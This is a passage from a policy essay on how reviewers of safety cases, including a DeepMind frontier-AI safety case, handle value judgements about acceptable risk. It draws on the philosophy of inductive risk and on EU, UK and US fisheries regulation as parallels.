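The 95 per cent confidence level is also a choice, which depends partly on how much one minds wrongly calling a system safe. At 99 per cent, the rule becomes roughly 4.6/n, and the number of trials needed rises from 30 million to 46 million. At 90 per cent, 23 million would be enough.

The threshold also involves a value judgement. If a system brought a benefit of $1 billion a year, the B/H rule would justify a limit of one in ten million only if the disaster cost $10 quadrillion, far more than the world economy produces in a year. For 1,000 deaths, that is $10 trillion a death. Anyone who adopted this limit would have to fear something much worse than 1,000 deaths, think that benefits to some people cannot justify killing others, or want a very wide margin for error. Each position is arguable, and a regulator that adopted one should say which. Buhl and colleagues offer this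 limit only as an example and don't defend it.

A limit on the risk from each system also does not determine how many systems society will accept. A hundred independent systems, each at the limit, would together carry a risk of about one in 100,000 a year.

Buhl and colleagues describe other ways to set the objective. Some industries use two limits: risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, risk below the lower limit requires no further action, and between the two the operator must take every reasonable precaution. Makers of autonomous vehicles often claim that their car is at least as safe as a human driver, which relies on the public's existing tolerance for road deaths. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are defined without reference to harm. Setting a capability threshold still involves a value judgement, even though it looks the most technical of these options, because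 someone has to decide that the harm a model could do just below the threshold is acceptable.

### Can scientists leave values to others?

If value judgements belong to whoever has the authority to make them, the obvious rule is that scientists should report only the facts. Philosophers call this the value-free ideal and have argued for decades about whether anyone can follow it.

The classic argument against it is in Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how confident the Manhattan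 Project scientists had required themselves to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had consciously put the question that way.

The possibility of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is called inductive risk. A reviewer who calls a developer's evidence "adequate" takes this risk on behalf of everyone the system could harm.

Jeffrey thought that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept them, and let other people act on those probabilities. In his example, a sample from a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus, which makes it probable, but not certain, that the whole batch is good. That probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child, so a scientist who only declares the batch good or bad will serve one of them badly.

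Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is no more a scientist's job than accepting any others. He admitted that his view faced great difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of probability, and that it didn't resemble science as people practise it, where textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a probability beside them.

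Jeffrey's objection is weaker against a reviewer of a safety case than against scientists in general. It relied on scientists not knowing what others will do with their results, whereas the reviewer knows that a regulator will approve or refuse a particular system in a particular setting. If the regulator has said how it weighs wrongly approving a system against wrongly refusing one, the reviewer can apply that weighting openly. If it hasn't, a probability would be more useful to the regulator than a verdict.

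Reviewers often can't supply a probability. For example, the verbal grades that Barrett and colleagues gave DeepMind's evidence show how strongly it supports a claim, not how likely the claim is to be true, so a regulator cannot compare "moderate confirmation" with B/H.

Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists also take inductive risks before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her examples come from experiments on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals usually develop cancer in both the dosed group and the control group, so researchers have to decide how large a difference between the groups to count as real. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, and only a better experiment, such as one with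 more animals, can reduce both errors. Researchers have therefore already chosen a balance between the two errors when a regulator sees the result.

AI tests involve the same choice. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind called some of its test thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". If a developer lowers the score at which it treats a model as dangerous, it will hold back more harmless models, and if it raises the score, it will release a larger number of dangerous ones. A reviewer who receives only "pass" or "fail" can't tell which mistake the developer was more anxious to avoid.

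Douglas argues that values can help determine how much evidence to demand, given the consequences of error, but never count as evidence themselves. Wanting a chemical to be harmless, for example, is no reason to believe that it is. A reviewer can likewise demand stronger proof because a mistake could kill thousands, but should not rate a test as more convincing because the model would be useful.

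The philosopher Gregor Betz defended value-free advice in 2013, arguing that scientists don't need to risk being wrong, or even supply a probability, because they can hedge their claims until hardly any doubt remains. They can give a range or state an assumption, as in "If the model performed as well as it could, it lacked the skill to complete these tasks." Someone who doubts the assumption can still accept the whole sentence. Betz's main example was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports how uncertain its findings are.

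His critics reply that a scientist must still decide how far to hedge, and that an adviser who hedges everything leaves the judgement to people less able to make it. The sentence about the model, for example, is almost certainly true, but the regulator needs to know whether the model was trying, and probably has less idea than the reviewer. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientific advisers cannot avoid value judgements for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. A reviewer whose template offers only "low", "medium" and "high" has to round the answer up or down, and either choice makes one kind of mistake more likely than the other.

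The chapter *Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes a reasonable middle position on Jeffrey's ideal, arguing that scientists can achieve it when their choice of methods adds little uncertainty and when others are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate what they report. Neither condition seems safe to assume for frontier AI, where testing methods are immature and developers have a stake in how regulators read the results.

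Not every estimate depends heavily on values. In a debate about climate models, Wendy Parker objected that one well-known argument exaggerates how much social values influence estimates of uncertainty. The size of that influence matters in safety cases too. A debatable choice of cut-off might change an estimated risk by a few per cent, while a different view of how bad a catastrophe would be can change the acceptable risk tenfold.

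Rudner and Douglas seem right that reviewers can't avoid value judgements entirely. But Jeffrey and Betz offer better advice about the largest ones, such as which harms count and how much risk to accept, because a reviewer can usually leave these to someone else. *Inductive risk*, a paper on whether inductive risk refutes value freedom, describes the ideal as requiring only that scientists avoid significant value judgements "as much as possible", which a reviewer can try to do. When a smaller judgement is unavoidable, the reviewer can at least write down what they chose and why.

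### Separating assessment from management

Chemical regulators have had to deal with this problem. In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government, distinguished risk assessment from risk management in its report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. Assessors estimate whether a chemical causes cancer, at what dose, and how many people are exposed to it. Managers decide what to do about the risk, taking account of costs, law and politics.

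The Council acknowledged that assessors constantly have to choose between assumptions when the evidence can't settle which is right, for instance when they use the effects of high doses on animals to predict the effects of low doses on people. It wanted agencies to write guidelines for these choices so that assessors wouldn't improvise them case by case. It also recommended a clear conceptual distinction between assessing risks and deciding how to manage them, without requiring separate organisations for each.

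*The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, a study of research on dioxins, takes the objection further, arguing that nobody can claim the assessment half is value-free and that the process must change to allow for that. The Council had itself revised its approach in 1996. In *Understanding Risk*, it wanted analysis and discussion to alternate from the start, with the people affected helping to define the problem. If officials and the public join in only after the assessors have finished, the assessors may have answered the wrong question, for example by counting cancer deaths when the people living near a site were worried about birth defects.

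An AI regulator could follow the first report by publishing default assumptions, for example that a model's failure on a capability test counts as evidence of safety only if the developer shows that the model performed as well as it could. Reviewers would then apply a public policy instead of their own level of caution. The regulator could follow the second report by consulting outsiders, before the developer designs its tests, about which harms a safety case must cover. Otherwise, the developer may spend months measuring the wrong thing before a reviewer sees the case.

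Discussion takes time, and the best-organised participants may not represent the people most at risk. But those people have a claim to be heard about what counts as harm, though not about whether a test was statistically sound.

### Two gaps in DeepMind's case

DeepMind left "severe harm" undefined because it thought society should set the threshold. In another paper, which Barrett and colleagues quote, the company described severe harms as those that "significantly harm humanity". It said that a self-driving car crash is clearly not severe, because fatal crashes happen regularly, and that a catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity clearly is. Anything in between, it wrote, "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide".

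DeepMind's modesty is appropriate, since a company has no special authority to say how much harm the public should tolerate. But society had not said which harms count as severe, and DeepMind still claimed that its model could not cause severe harm. Nobody can test that claim without knowing which harms it rules out. DeepMind could have adopted a provisional definition, said where it came from and invited others to change it. The company also answered part of the question itself. By excluding harms that happen regularly, it treated familiar harms as less serious, and not everyone would agree with that.

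The reviewers used public sources to fill the gap. By their account, New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at more than 50 people dead or severely injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. Britain's National Protective Security Authority defines severe harm as 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties, or economic losses in the billions of pounds. The reviewers set their own threshold at a single incident that causes more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties, or losses above $1 billion.

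These figures are reasonable, but other reasonable people have chosen different ones. An accident that killed 500 people would be severe under the reviewers' definition but would not breach the illustrative objective in Buhl and colleagues' paper, which starts at 1,000 deaths. The same paper also describes catastrophe as damage in the tens of thousands of lives. A model capable of causing the accident could therefore fail one safety case and pass another with the same test results.

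The other gap concerns the doubts DeepMind raised about its own argument. It acknowledged, for instance, that its comparisons with human performance relied on very few people, and that oversight might be weaker for AI than for employees when humans must review large volumes of AI-written code. It also noted that a developer might have economic reasons to supervise its models less strictly. DeepMind called these doubts, or "defeaters", important but said that the safety case would hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues inferred that the company had judged the remaining risks acceptable, although it had neither estimated them nor explained why it would accept them.

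Two steps are missing here. DeepMind would first have to estimate how likely each defeater is to hold and how much harm would follow, which is mostly a matter of evidence. Someone would then have to decide whether that risk is acceptable. The doubt about economic incentives shows why the developer shouldn't decide alone, because the company that saves money by weakening oversight would also be judging whether weaker oversight is acceptable.

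The reviewers' own standard isn't quite settled either. In one place they allow doubts to remain if someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk, but in another they say a completed safety case should have no defeaters. The stricter version may suit a railway signal, but few safety cases for frontier AI could meet it, so a reviewer who applied it would in effect be deciding that society should wait for frontier AI.

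### What the reviewer can do

A reviewer who finds an unsupported value judgement can return the case to the developer, flag the judgement for the decision-maker, report the conclusions that follow from several different values, or substitute a value of its own.

Returning the case leaves the burden of proof with the developer. It also saves the reviewer from spending months on evidence for a claim that nobody has defined. But it causes delay, and a reviewer that can return a case indefinitely has a veto that no one gave it. It also doesn't guarantee a legitimate answer, because a developer told to define severe harm may choose a definition that lets its model pass. Returning the case works best when only the developer can supply what is missing, such as its estimate of a risk or its reasons for tolerating that risk.

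Flagging a value judgement is quick and leaves the decision with the person who has to answer for it. The reviewer might write: "The conclusion assumes that an outage costing $900 million is not severe. We take no view on this." But a busy minister can easily ignore a flag, especially if it is one of forty in an appendix. A bare flag also doesn't show how much the judgement matters. In a good flag, the reviewer names the judgement, explains what depends on it and asks the decision-maker for a written answer.

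Conditional findings supply the missing information. Return to the system with a benefit of $1 billion, and suppose the reviewers think the probability of failure lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8 per cent:

| If failure would cost | Approval is worthwhile below | What the B/H rule recommends |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1 per cent | Approve, anywhere in the range |
| $250 billion | 0.4 per cent | Depends on where in the range the true figure lies |
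| $1,000 billion | 0.1 per cent | Refuse, anywhere in the range |

The regulator learns more from this than from any single verdict. A regulator that holds the first or last view of the cost can stop commissioning tests to narrow the range, because no figure within the range would change its decision. More evidence would help only a regulator that holds the middle view.

With four disputed judgements and three options for each, the method produces 81 combinations. Reviewers therefore have to choose which ones to show, and that choice can influence the reader. A regulator under pressure can also pick the row in the table that allows what it already wanted. This is harder if the regulator states its risk tolerance, the probability of a specified harm that it will accept, before it sees the results. Some fisheries managers do this by setting an acceptable chance of overfishing before scientists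 calculate a catch limit.

Substituting a value lets a reviewer finish the review. Barrett and colleagues needed a definition of severe harm to search for counter-examples. They labelled the definition as their own and explained where it came from, so a reader who prefers another threshold can work out what would change. For example, the Knight Capital loss would have qualified as severe under a threshold of $400 million.

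It is dangerous for reviewers to substitute their own value judgements for the government's without saying so. A cautious panel could reject every frontier model for "insufficient evidence" when its real objection is to the level of risk the government has chosen to accept. A panel sympathetic to industry could do the opposite, and in both cases the public would think that science had settled the question. The scientists may well have better-considered values than the minister, but the minister should decide how much risk to accept because voters can remove a minister from office.

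Before choosing among these responses, a reviewer should check whether the judgement affects the conclusion. If the conclusion would be the same under every value a reasonable person might hold, one sentence saying so is enough. If not, it will usually be best to give conditional findings and flag them clearly, and the reviewer can use their own value as a labelled placeholder until the decision-maker decides.

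DeepMind's two gaps would then need different treatment. For severe harm, a reviewer could test the argument against two or three published thresholds and ask the regulator which one it wants. The reviewer should send the unresolved defeaters back to DeepMind, because a regulator can't sensibly accept a risk that nobody has tried to estimate. Barrett and colleagues suggest one way to answer the doubt about incentives. DeepMind could limit its claim to a specific environment with specific oversight, and agree that the safety case lapses if that oversight is not in place.

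## How do fisheries scientists vet a case submitted by an interested party?

Since 2014, European governments have sent a committee of scientists evidence that their fishing fleets deserve exemptions from a rule against throwing fish back into the sea. The committee reviews the evidence and the European Commission decides. This is the closest parallel in fisheries to the review of a safety case, because the party that wants permission writes the argument, and the law sets tests, such as "high" survival and "disproportionate" cost, that evidence alone can't define. The stakes are far lower than for frontier AI, but the committee has more than a decade of experience and has recorded what went wrong.

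### The rule and its exemptions

Fishers often discard part of their catch because the fish are too small, worth too little or over the quota, and many of the discarded fish die. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1380/2013* (2013) requires fishers to bring ashore everything they catch of species with catch limits, and to count it against their quotas. This "landing obligation" took effect in stages between 2015 and 2019. It gives fishers a reason to avoid catching unwanted fish.

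Article 15 of the regulation allows two main kinds of exemption. Fishers may discard a species if "scientific evidence demonstrates high survival rates", given the gear, the fishing practices and the ecosystem. Landing such fish would kill many that could have lived. A *de minimis* exemption lets fishers discard a small share of the catch, normally up to 5 per cent, if more selective fishing is very difficult or if handling the unwanted fish would be disproportionately costly. These discards don't count against quotas, but fishers must record them all.

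### From request to decision

Countries that fish the same sea apply together by sending the Commission a joint recommendation with supporting evidence. They first consult advisory councils, which include the fishing industry and other interest groups. The Commission then asks the Scientific, Technical and Economic Committee for Fisheries (STECF) to evaluate the recommendation. STECF is an advisory body whose members must act independently of their employers. An expert group assesses the recommendation first, and the full committee reviews the group's report.

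If the Commission agrees to the exemption, it adopts a delegated act, a regulation made under powers that the European Parliament and the Council of ministers have given it. Either body can still block the act by objecting.

The Commission is free to disagree with STECF, because Article 6 only requires the EU to adopt conservation measures "taking into account" scientific advice. In the background to STECF's *Evaluation of Joint Recommendations on the Landing Obligation* (2021), the Commission described a stricter practice of adopting exemptions when STECF's advice is "positive", but that advice is often neither positive nor negative.

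The committee also has little time. In 2021 its expert group met online for five days to assess more than 50 requests. The Commission then gave the countries five days to fill the gaps the group had found, and a reviewer checked the additions within a week. STECF reported that the additions were mostly catch data missing from the original requests. Only a trial at sea or a dedicated study could have filled the larger gaps, so the additions didn't change the group's conclusions. STECF suggested that the Commission might make basic catch data a condition of evaluation.

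### A lobster exemption in numbers

By 2019, EU law exempted Norway lobster (langoustine) caught by trawlers in the seas around Ireland and south-west Britain from the landing obligation, on the grounds of high survival after discarding. Britain kept the exemption after leaving the EU. Catchpole, Desender and Stott (2021) reassessed it for Cefas, a British government science agency, in *A review of existing and proposed exemptions from the Landing Obligation*.

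They found only one robust survival study from the area, a summer trial of a trawl with a panel of large meshes through which fish could escape. It estimated survival at 64 per cent, with a range of 58 to 79 per cent. By the reviewers' count, it covered one of the area's eight stock units. Recent studies from the wider region ranged from 43 to 79 per cent, and some older ones were as low as 10 per cent. The recent estimates also didn't account for predators or for whether the lobsters landed on a seabed where they could live. Catchpole and colleagues therefore expected true survival to be lower.

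The effect on the stock depends on how many animals fishers discard as well as on how many survive:

dead discards = catch × discard rate × (1 − survival rate)

In 2018 the British fleet caught about 5,504 tonnes of Norway lobster in the area and discarded about 355 of them. The range of survival estimates then gives the following results:

| Survival rate | Where the figure comes from | Dead discards | Share of the catch |
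|---|---|---|---|
| 79 per cent | Highest recent estimate | 74 tonnes | 1.4 per cent |
| 64 per cent | The area's only study | 128 tonnes | 2.3 per cent |
| 43 per cent | Lowest recent estimate | 202 tonnes | 3.7 per cent |
| 10 per cent | Lowest older estimate | 319 tonnes | 5.8 per cent |

The tonnages imply that fishers discarded 6.4 per cent of the catch, but the same page of the Cefas review gives the discard rate as 12.9 per cent. If the higher rate is right, every figure in the last two columns doubles. The choice of discard rate therefore matters about as much as the choice between 64 and 30 per cent survival.

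Catchpole and colleagues recommended continuing the exemption. They judged the risk to the stock low, provided that stock assessments counted the dead discards and used cautious survival estimates. They didn't say what survival rate counts as high.

STECF faced a harder version of this case in the western Mediterranean, where countries asked in 2024 to renew exemptions for Norway lobster beyond that year. For animals caught in pots, they submitted survival estimates only from the North Sea. In its *Evaluation of joint recommendations on the landing obligation, technical measures* (2025), STECF rejected the comparison because the Mediterranean's warmer water and air reduce survival after release. It also questioned whether anyone needed the exemption, since France reported no discards and Spain and Italy caught very little. For trawled lobsters, the studies mostly measured how lively the animals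 were on deck or in a laboratory. The committee doubted that this showed how many would survive a return to depths of more than 300 metres.

STECF sometimes accepts evidence from other areas and gear. In the same round, it considered a request about Venus clams that also relied on such evidence. Because the seabeds and dredges were similar and some of the studies came from nearby, it accepted that more than 90 per cent of the clams probably survive, but it still wanted local trials to confirm this.

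These are scientific judgements about whether a result from one setting holds in another. The same problem arises when a developer uses tests of one model to argue for the safety of its successor. Catchpole and colleagues describe how a good local fisheries study can first support an exemption for a whole region and then, through technical similarities between fisheries, for other regions. Eventually "the fate of a few hundred fish" may be the basis for exemptions in several seas.

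### What counts as "high" survival?

STECF has been much less willing to say what survival rate is high enough. According to one STECF report, its expert group described survival in some rays as "high (>50%)", but the committee has not adopted that figure as a general test. In 2021 STECF called it "problematic" to assess what constitutes high survival, and in 2024 it still found the question "challenging". The Commission has had to decide case by case, and by 2018 it had approved exemptions for species whose survival in experiments ranged from 46 to 90 per cent.

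The committee attributes its difficulty mostly to the evidence. There are few studies, their results vary widely, and many factors affect whether a fish survives. More research would help, but it wouldn't settle what survival rate counts as "high". Someone who mainly wants to avoid waste might accept 30 per cent, since landing the fish would kill all of them. But someone who wants fishers to use more selective nets might demand 90 per cent, because an exemption reduces their incentive to switch.

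STECF rightly insists on looking at survival and discard rates together. Suppose that one fleet discards 5 per cent of its catch and 60 per cent of those fish live, while another discards 40 per cent and 80 per cent live. The second fleet has the better survival rate, but the discarded fish that die make up 8 per cent of its catch, against 2 per cent for the first. A regulator that looked only for a survival rate of at least 70 per cent would exempt the second fleet and not the first.

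This makes much of the dispute about how many fish die and whether the stock can sustain the loss, which scientists are well placed to assess. Someone still has to make a value judgement about how much extra mortality is acceptable.

### When are costs "disproportionate"?

STECF has been blunter about costs. In 2021 it wrote that there was "no scientific methodology" for deciding whether a given extra cost was disproportionate, however detailed the calculations. In 2024 it again found "no objective means" of defining the term. STECF's *82nd Plenary Report* (2026), from a meeting in July, repeats that there is "no strict threshold" and adds that the judgement can only be qualitative and made case by case.

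The committee refuses to say how much cost is too much, but it still checks the numbers. In 2024 Belgium submitted a detailed cost analysis in support of an exemption for lemon sole. STECF's expert group noticed that Belgium had attributed the whole extra cost of handling unwanted fish to that one species, which made the exemption look far more valuable than it was. In a request about deep-water shrimps, the scientists found that the cost studies covered coastal trawling, which catches a different mix of species. They also found that fishers discarded less than 0.05 per cent of the shrimps, too little to justify the exemption.

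When a country claims that costs are disproportionate without supporting the claim, STECF criticises the lack of support and assesses what it can. It compares the amount that fishers would be allowed to discard with the amount of unwanted fish they catch, and looks at the state of the stock. In 2026 STECF concluded that requests based on cost must include the data for these comparisons.

This is a sensible way to review the evidence, but it doesn't settle the legal question of whether a cost is disproportionate. An applicant can assert that it is, the scientists can decline to judge, and the Commission can approve the exemption without anyone setting a threshold. The European Union's regulation partly addresses this by allowing exemptions on cost grounds only for fishing gear whose unwanted catch stays below "a certain percentage", which policymakers are supposed to set in a plan. In 2021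 STECF suggested that countries follow this wording more closely. A published percentage would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would show who had made the judgement.

Calculating an exemption also involves value judgements. The law limits a de minimis exemption to a percentage of the total catch, and countries have disagreed about which catch to use. Suppose beam trawlers take 1,000 tonnes of sole and plaice, along with 20 tonnes of undersized whiting. An allowance of 2 per cent of the whiting would let them discard 400 kilograms, while 2 per cent of the sole and plaice would let them discard all 20 tonnes. One North Sea exemption for whiting uses the second method. STECF's expert group pointed out such methods but said it could not decide whether they were a correct reading of the law. Catchpole and colleagues warned that a broad definition of "total catch" can leave fishers with no incentive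 to reduce unwanted catches.

Reviewers of a safety case could likewise leave the choice of denominator to the regulator and calculate how much the conclusion depends on it.

### Approving now and asking for evidence later

The Commission can grant an exemption temporarily and ask for more evidence. It granted several exemptions for 2021 for one year only, and required the countries concerned to send more data by 1 May so that STECF could review the exemptions again. For plaice, skates and rays, countries also had to develop "roadmaps" for improving the survival evidence.

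Temporary approval suits cases where the possible harm is limited and scientists can get the missing evidence. It lets a fleet keep working while scientists run the trials, and it gives the applicant a deadline. But a deadline only works if missing it has consequences, and a year is short for planning a study, finding vessels and monitoring the fish. The pandemic made these tasks harder in 2021. STECF also found that the roadmaps needed clearer objectives and a timetable, because without them it would struggle to tell whether countries were making progress.

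Some applicants offer little new evidence. In the southern North Sea, an exemption allowed trawlers with fairly small meshes to discard undersized whiting and cod, within a limit of 5 per cent. It was due to expire at the end of 2021. When the countries asked to extend it, the expert group of the Scientific, Technical and Economic Committee for Fisheries (STECF) found that they had supplied "very limited new information".

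The evidence they had supplied raised further questions. One document reported that fishers discarded 56 per cent of the whiting they caught. French observers' data suggested that discards of the undersized fish covered by the exemption were below the 5 per cent limit, but the observers had sampled only French vessels, and in the eastern Channel, not the southern North Sea. The expert group thought the two fisheries were essentially the same but couldn't tell whether they discarded similar amounts. It acknowledged that recorded discards under the exemption were small, at 18 tonnes of whiting in 2020.

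The group repeated its earlier criticisms and noted that gear for avoiding unwanted whiting was "readily available". That finding would be strong evidence against a claim that selective fishing is very difficult to achieve, but much weaker evidence against a claim that handling the fish costs too much.

Some exemptions carry conditions about how people fish instead of deadlines for data. A survival exemption may apply only at certain depths, in certain months or to short tows, because fish are more likely to survive under those conditions. For several plaice and sole exemptions, Catchpole and colleagues found no evidence that anyone applied or enforced the limits. In 2024 STECF found the same gap in the request for trawled Norway lobster, where some existing exemptions apply only in certain months because of the temperature. A survival estimate that holds only for short tows in cool water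 can't be relied on at sea unless someone enforces those limits. Similarly, an AI regulator that approves a model on condition that the developer monitors it would need someone to check the monitoring.

### The Cefas review

After leaving the EU, Britain could decide for itself which exemptions to keep, so the government gave its scientists a different task. It commissioned Cefas to review the 50 exemptions it had inherited and four new proposals, and to recommend what to do about each one as well as assess the evidence.

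Catchpole and colleagues recommended continuing 32 of the inherited exemptions, modifying 11 and ending seven. Of those seven, three would be replaced by new exemptions, one had no relevant survival evidence, and three had little evidence of any kind. The reviewers supported all four new proposals, one with a change. Cefas had helped choose these proposals with officials and the fishing industry, so it added a separate internal evaluation to keep its review impartial.

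The two remits led to noticeably different advice on whiting and cod in the southern North Sea. STECF's experts only described the missing data. In the same year, Cefas recommended replacing the exemption with one that covered only undersized whiting. The difference probably has little to do with the scientists' training or outlook, since Thomas Catchpole, the lead author of the Cefas review, also co-wrote STECF's 2021 advice.

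Catchpole and colleagues acknowledged that the legal criteria were so subjective that the final decision "cannot be based solely on scientific evaluation". They then gave a recommendation on every exemption, considering the evidence, the risk to fish stocks and the scope for better fishing practices. British governments make the decisions and were free to reject this advice.

A recommendation of this kind involves little value judgement when there is no evidence. Cefas advised ending a survival exemption for turbot because no relevant survival study existed, and almost any reading of "high survival" would lead to the same answer. The advice to "continue" the Norway lobster exemption is harder to interpret. The reviewers may have considered 64 per cent survival high, or they may have thought the stock could tolerate the deaths whatever the survival rate, which isn't the legal test. A minister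 who disagreed with only one of these judgements wouldn't know whether to follow the advice.

### Which remit keeps advice and decision apart?

STECF's remit is better for this purpose. Its scientists can criticise a cost estimate without endorsing a view of what fishers should have to pay, and readers can tell which conclusions are scientific. A recommendation to continue or end an exemption combines the scientific assessment with a judgement about what fishers should have to pay.

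But advice without a recommendation is easy to misuse. In its background to STECF's July 2026 meeting, the Commission wrote that the current exemptions "were adopted based on scientific advice and evaluations" from STECF. At the same meeting, the committee observed that the evidence countries had submitted for their 2023 requests was mostly insufficient for a robust assessment. The Commission's statement is accurate in that STECF did evaluate the requests, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the scientists had found the exemptions justified.

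If the scientists recommend ending an exemption and a minister keeps it, everyone can see the disagreement. It would be harder to see under Cefas's remit. Clear recommendations are also more useful to a small regulator that lacks the staff to interpret a long report full of caveats. An AI regulator might reasonably want both advantages.

A regulator could get a plain answer from scientific reviewers without asking them to choose its policy. It would first publish its own threshold, such as the share of a catch that may die through discarding, and the reviewers would then say whether the evidence shows that a request meets it. The reviewers could answer simply "continue" or "discontinue", but the regulator would make the value judgement. No single threshold would suit every fishery, and probably none would suit every AI system. Where a general threshold doesn't fit, the regulator could set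 one for the particular case before it asks for the review.

If the regulator won't name a threshold, reviewers should decline to invent one, as STECF does. They should also state that they have not found the request justified, so that nobody mistakes their evaluation for an endorsement.

### Weak evidence, year after year

Neither remit ensures that applicants submit good evidence. In 2021 STECF saw progress but still complained about generic information, justifications countries had used before, and some requests with no supporting information. In 2024 it concluded that the requests "lacked a robust scientific foundation", used data from other fisheries or species, or merely cited old documents. Many of its earlier criticisms still applied.

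By 2026 there was a rough measure of the problem. A contractor working for the Commission had gone back over 73 requests that STECF's experts assessed in 2023, covering the North Sea and the Atlantic waters from Scotland to Spain and Portugal. STECF reports how the contractor graded the evidence:

| Evidence | Requests |
|---|---|
| Robust | 4 |
| Moderate | 33 |
| Limited | 35 |
| No data | 1 |

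The contractor devised the grades, and another reader might have set the boundaries between them differently. But only two of the 73 requests were for new exemptions. Nearly all the others were for renewals of permissions that fleets already had, so the countries had had time to gather evidence from the fishery in question.

The exemptions also seem to have done little to change how people fish. The law's aim is selective fishing, with exemptions meant for difficult cases, but in 2024 STECF concluded that countries used the exemptions mainly to maintain the "status quo". Stockhausen's *How the Implementation of the Landing Obligation Was Weakened* likewise finds that the rule had not reduced unwanted catches as far as it could have.

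STECF has mostly responded by improving its templates for requests, which it developed in 2016 and refined in 2022. In 2024 it complained that countries still often fell short of what it had asked for, despite repeated guidance. According to the contractor's report, part of the problem was the templates, which may not have been well designed to obtain the necessary information. STECF therefore endorsed new templates in 2026, to be accompanied by written guidance, a completed example and a workshop for the countries' experts.

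In the new templates, countries describe the whole fleet and then the part that would use the exemption, so that reviewers can see how much fishing it would cover. Countries objected to the extra work and questioned whether they should have to report the number of vessels. STECF clarified its definitions but kept the vessel numbers, because without them it can't judge the scale of an exemption. It also added a column for other species in the catch, since an exemption for one stock may lead to more fishing and so harm another.

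Better forms will help countries that have the data but don't know what to send. Countries without the data would still need to run survival studies in the field, which are expensive, and a country that expects to renew its exemption without one has little reason to commission it. STECF's reports don't establish how far this explains the weak submissions, and some small fisheries may lack the means to do better. The committee can only describe the gaps, but the Commission can refuse to renew an exemption.

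In 2021 STECF suggested that it should evaluate only requests with basic catch data, which would have penalised applicants for poor submissions at an early stage. By 2026 the committee was asking that every future request "as a minimum" provide data on catches, unwanted catches and discard rates for each stock, with survival rates where relevant. The current exemptions expire by the end of 2027, and the Commission will then have to decide what to do with requests that don't meet this minimum.

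## Who decides the acceptable risk when catch limits are set?

Scientists cannot count fish precisely, so every catch limit carries some risk of overfishing, and someone has to decide how much risk to accept. In the United States, a regional council chooses the risk, and its scientists use that choice to set a maximum catch that the council may not exceed. In the European Union, scientists recommend a catch and ministers may go above it. In Canada, a single department does the science, manages the fisheries and advises the minister who decides.

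### A council's risk, a committee's ceiling

Eight regional councils manage fishing in US federal waters. *Setting Annual Catch Limits* (The Pew Charitable Trusts, 2012) describes their members as local stakeholders, including fishermen. Each council has a Scientific and Statistical Committee to advise it. Overfishing continued for decades under this system, and in 2006 Congress made the scientists' advice binding. Section 1852 of title 16 of the U.S. Code (2012) requires each council to "develop annual catch limits for each of its managed fisheries". These limits "may not exceed the fishing level recommendations" of the scientific committee or of a separate peer review process.

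NOAA Fisheries' *Setting an Annual Catch Limit* describes the steps. Scientists estimate the overfishing limit, the catch above which the stock is being fished too hard. The committee lowers that figure to allow for scientific uncertainty and recommends the result as the "acceptable biological catch". The council then sets the annual limit at or below the recommendation, often exactly at it.

How far the committee lowers the figure depends on how much risk the council will accept. Suppose that the true overfishing limit is as likely to be above the scientists' estimate as below it, and that the natural logarithm of the true limit follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.5, the true limit will be within a factor of about 1.6 of the estimate roughly two times in three. If σ is 1.0, the factor is about 2.7.

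A catch causes overfishing if it exceeds the true limit. The probability of that is Φ((ln catch − ln overfishing limit)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this equal to the probability that the council accepts, and solving for the catch, gives:

acceptable catch = overfishing limit × exp(z × σ)

Here z is the normal quantile of the accepted probability. It is zero for a probability of 0.50 and negative for anything lower, so a more cautious council gets a smaller catch. For an estimated overfishing limit of 10,000 tonnes:

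| Accepted probability of overfishing | z | Catch if σ = 0.5 | Catch if σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 10,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
| 0.40 | −0.253 | 8,810 tonnes | 7,760 tonnes |
| 0.30 | −0.524 | 7,690 tonnes | 5,920 tonnes |

The scientists who assessed the stock supplied the 10,000 tonnes, the committee supplied σ, and the council chose the probability. A fisherman who thinks the limit is too low can therefore tell whether to dispute the stock assessment, the committee's view of its accuracy or the council's caution.

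A court ruling and federal guidelines limit the risk the council can accept. In 1999 the federal fisheries service set a quota for summer flounder that had an 18 per cent chance of meeting its conservation target. A federal appeals court struck the quota down in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Daley* (2000), holding that it needed at least a 50 per cent chance of meeting the target. Federal guidelines now say that the probability of overfishing may not exceed 50 per cent and should be lower. Councils write their own risk policies within that limit, and the New England Fishery Management Council's *Risk Policy Workshop* (2013) was one attempt to work out what such a policy should contain.

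This is the clearest separation of advice from decision in fisheries, but the table also shows a weakness in it. With σ at 0.5, the catch limit falls by about 1,120 tonnes if the council lowers its accepted probability from 0.40 to 0.30, and by about 1,050 tonnes if the council stays at 0.40 but the committee doubles σ. Scientists who thought their council reckless could therefore get nearly the same reduction by exaggerating the uncertainty, and scientists who sympathised with the fleet could raise the limit by understating it.

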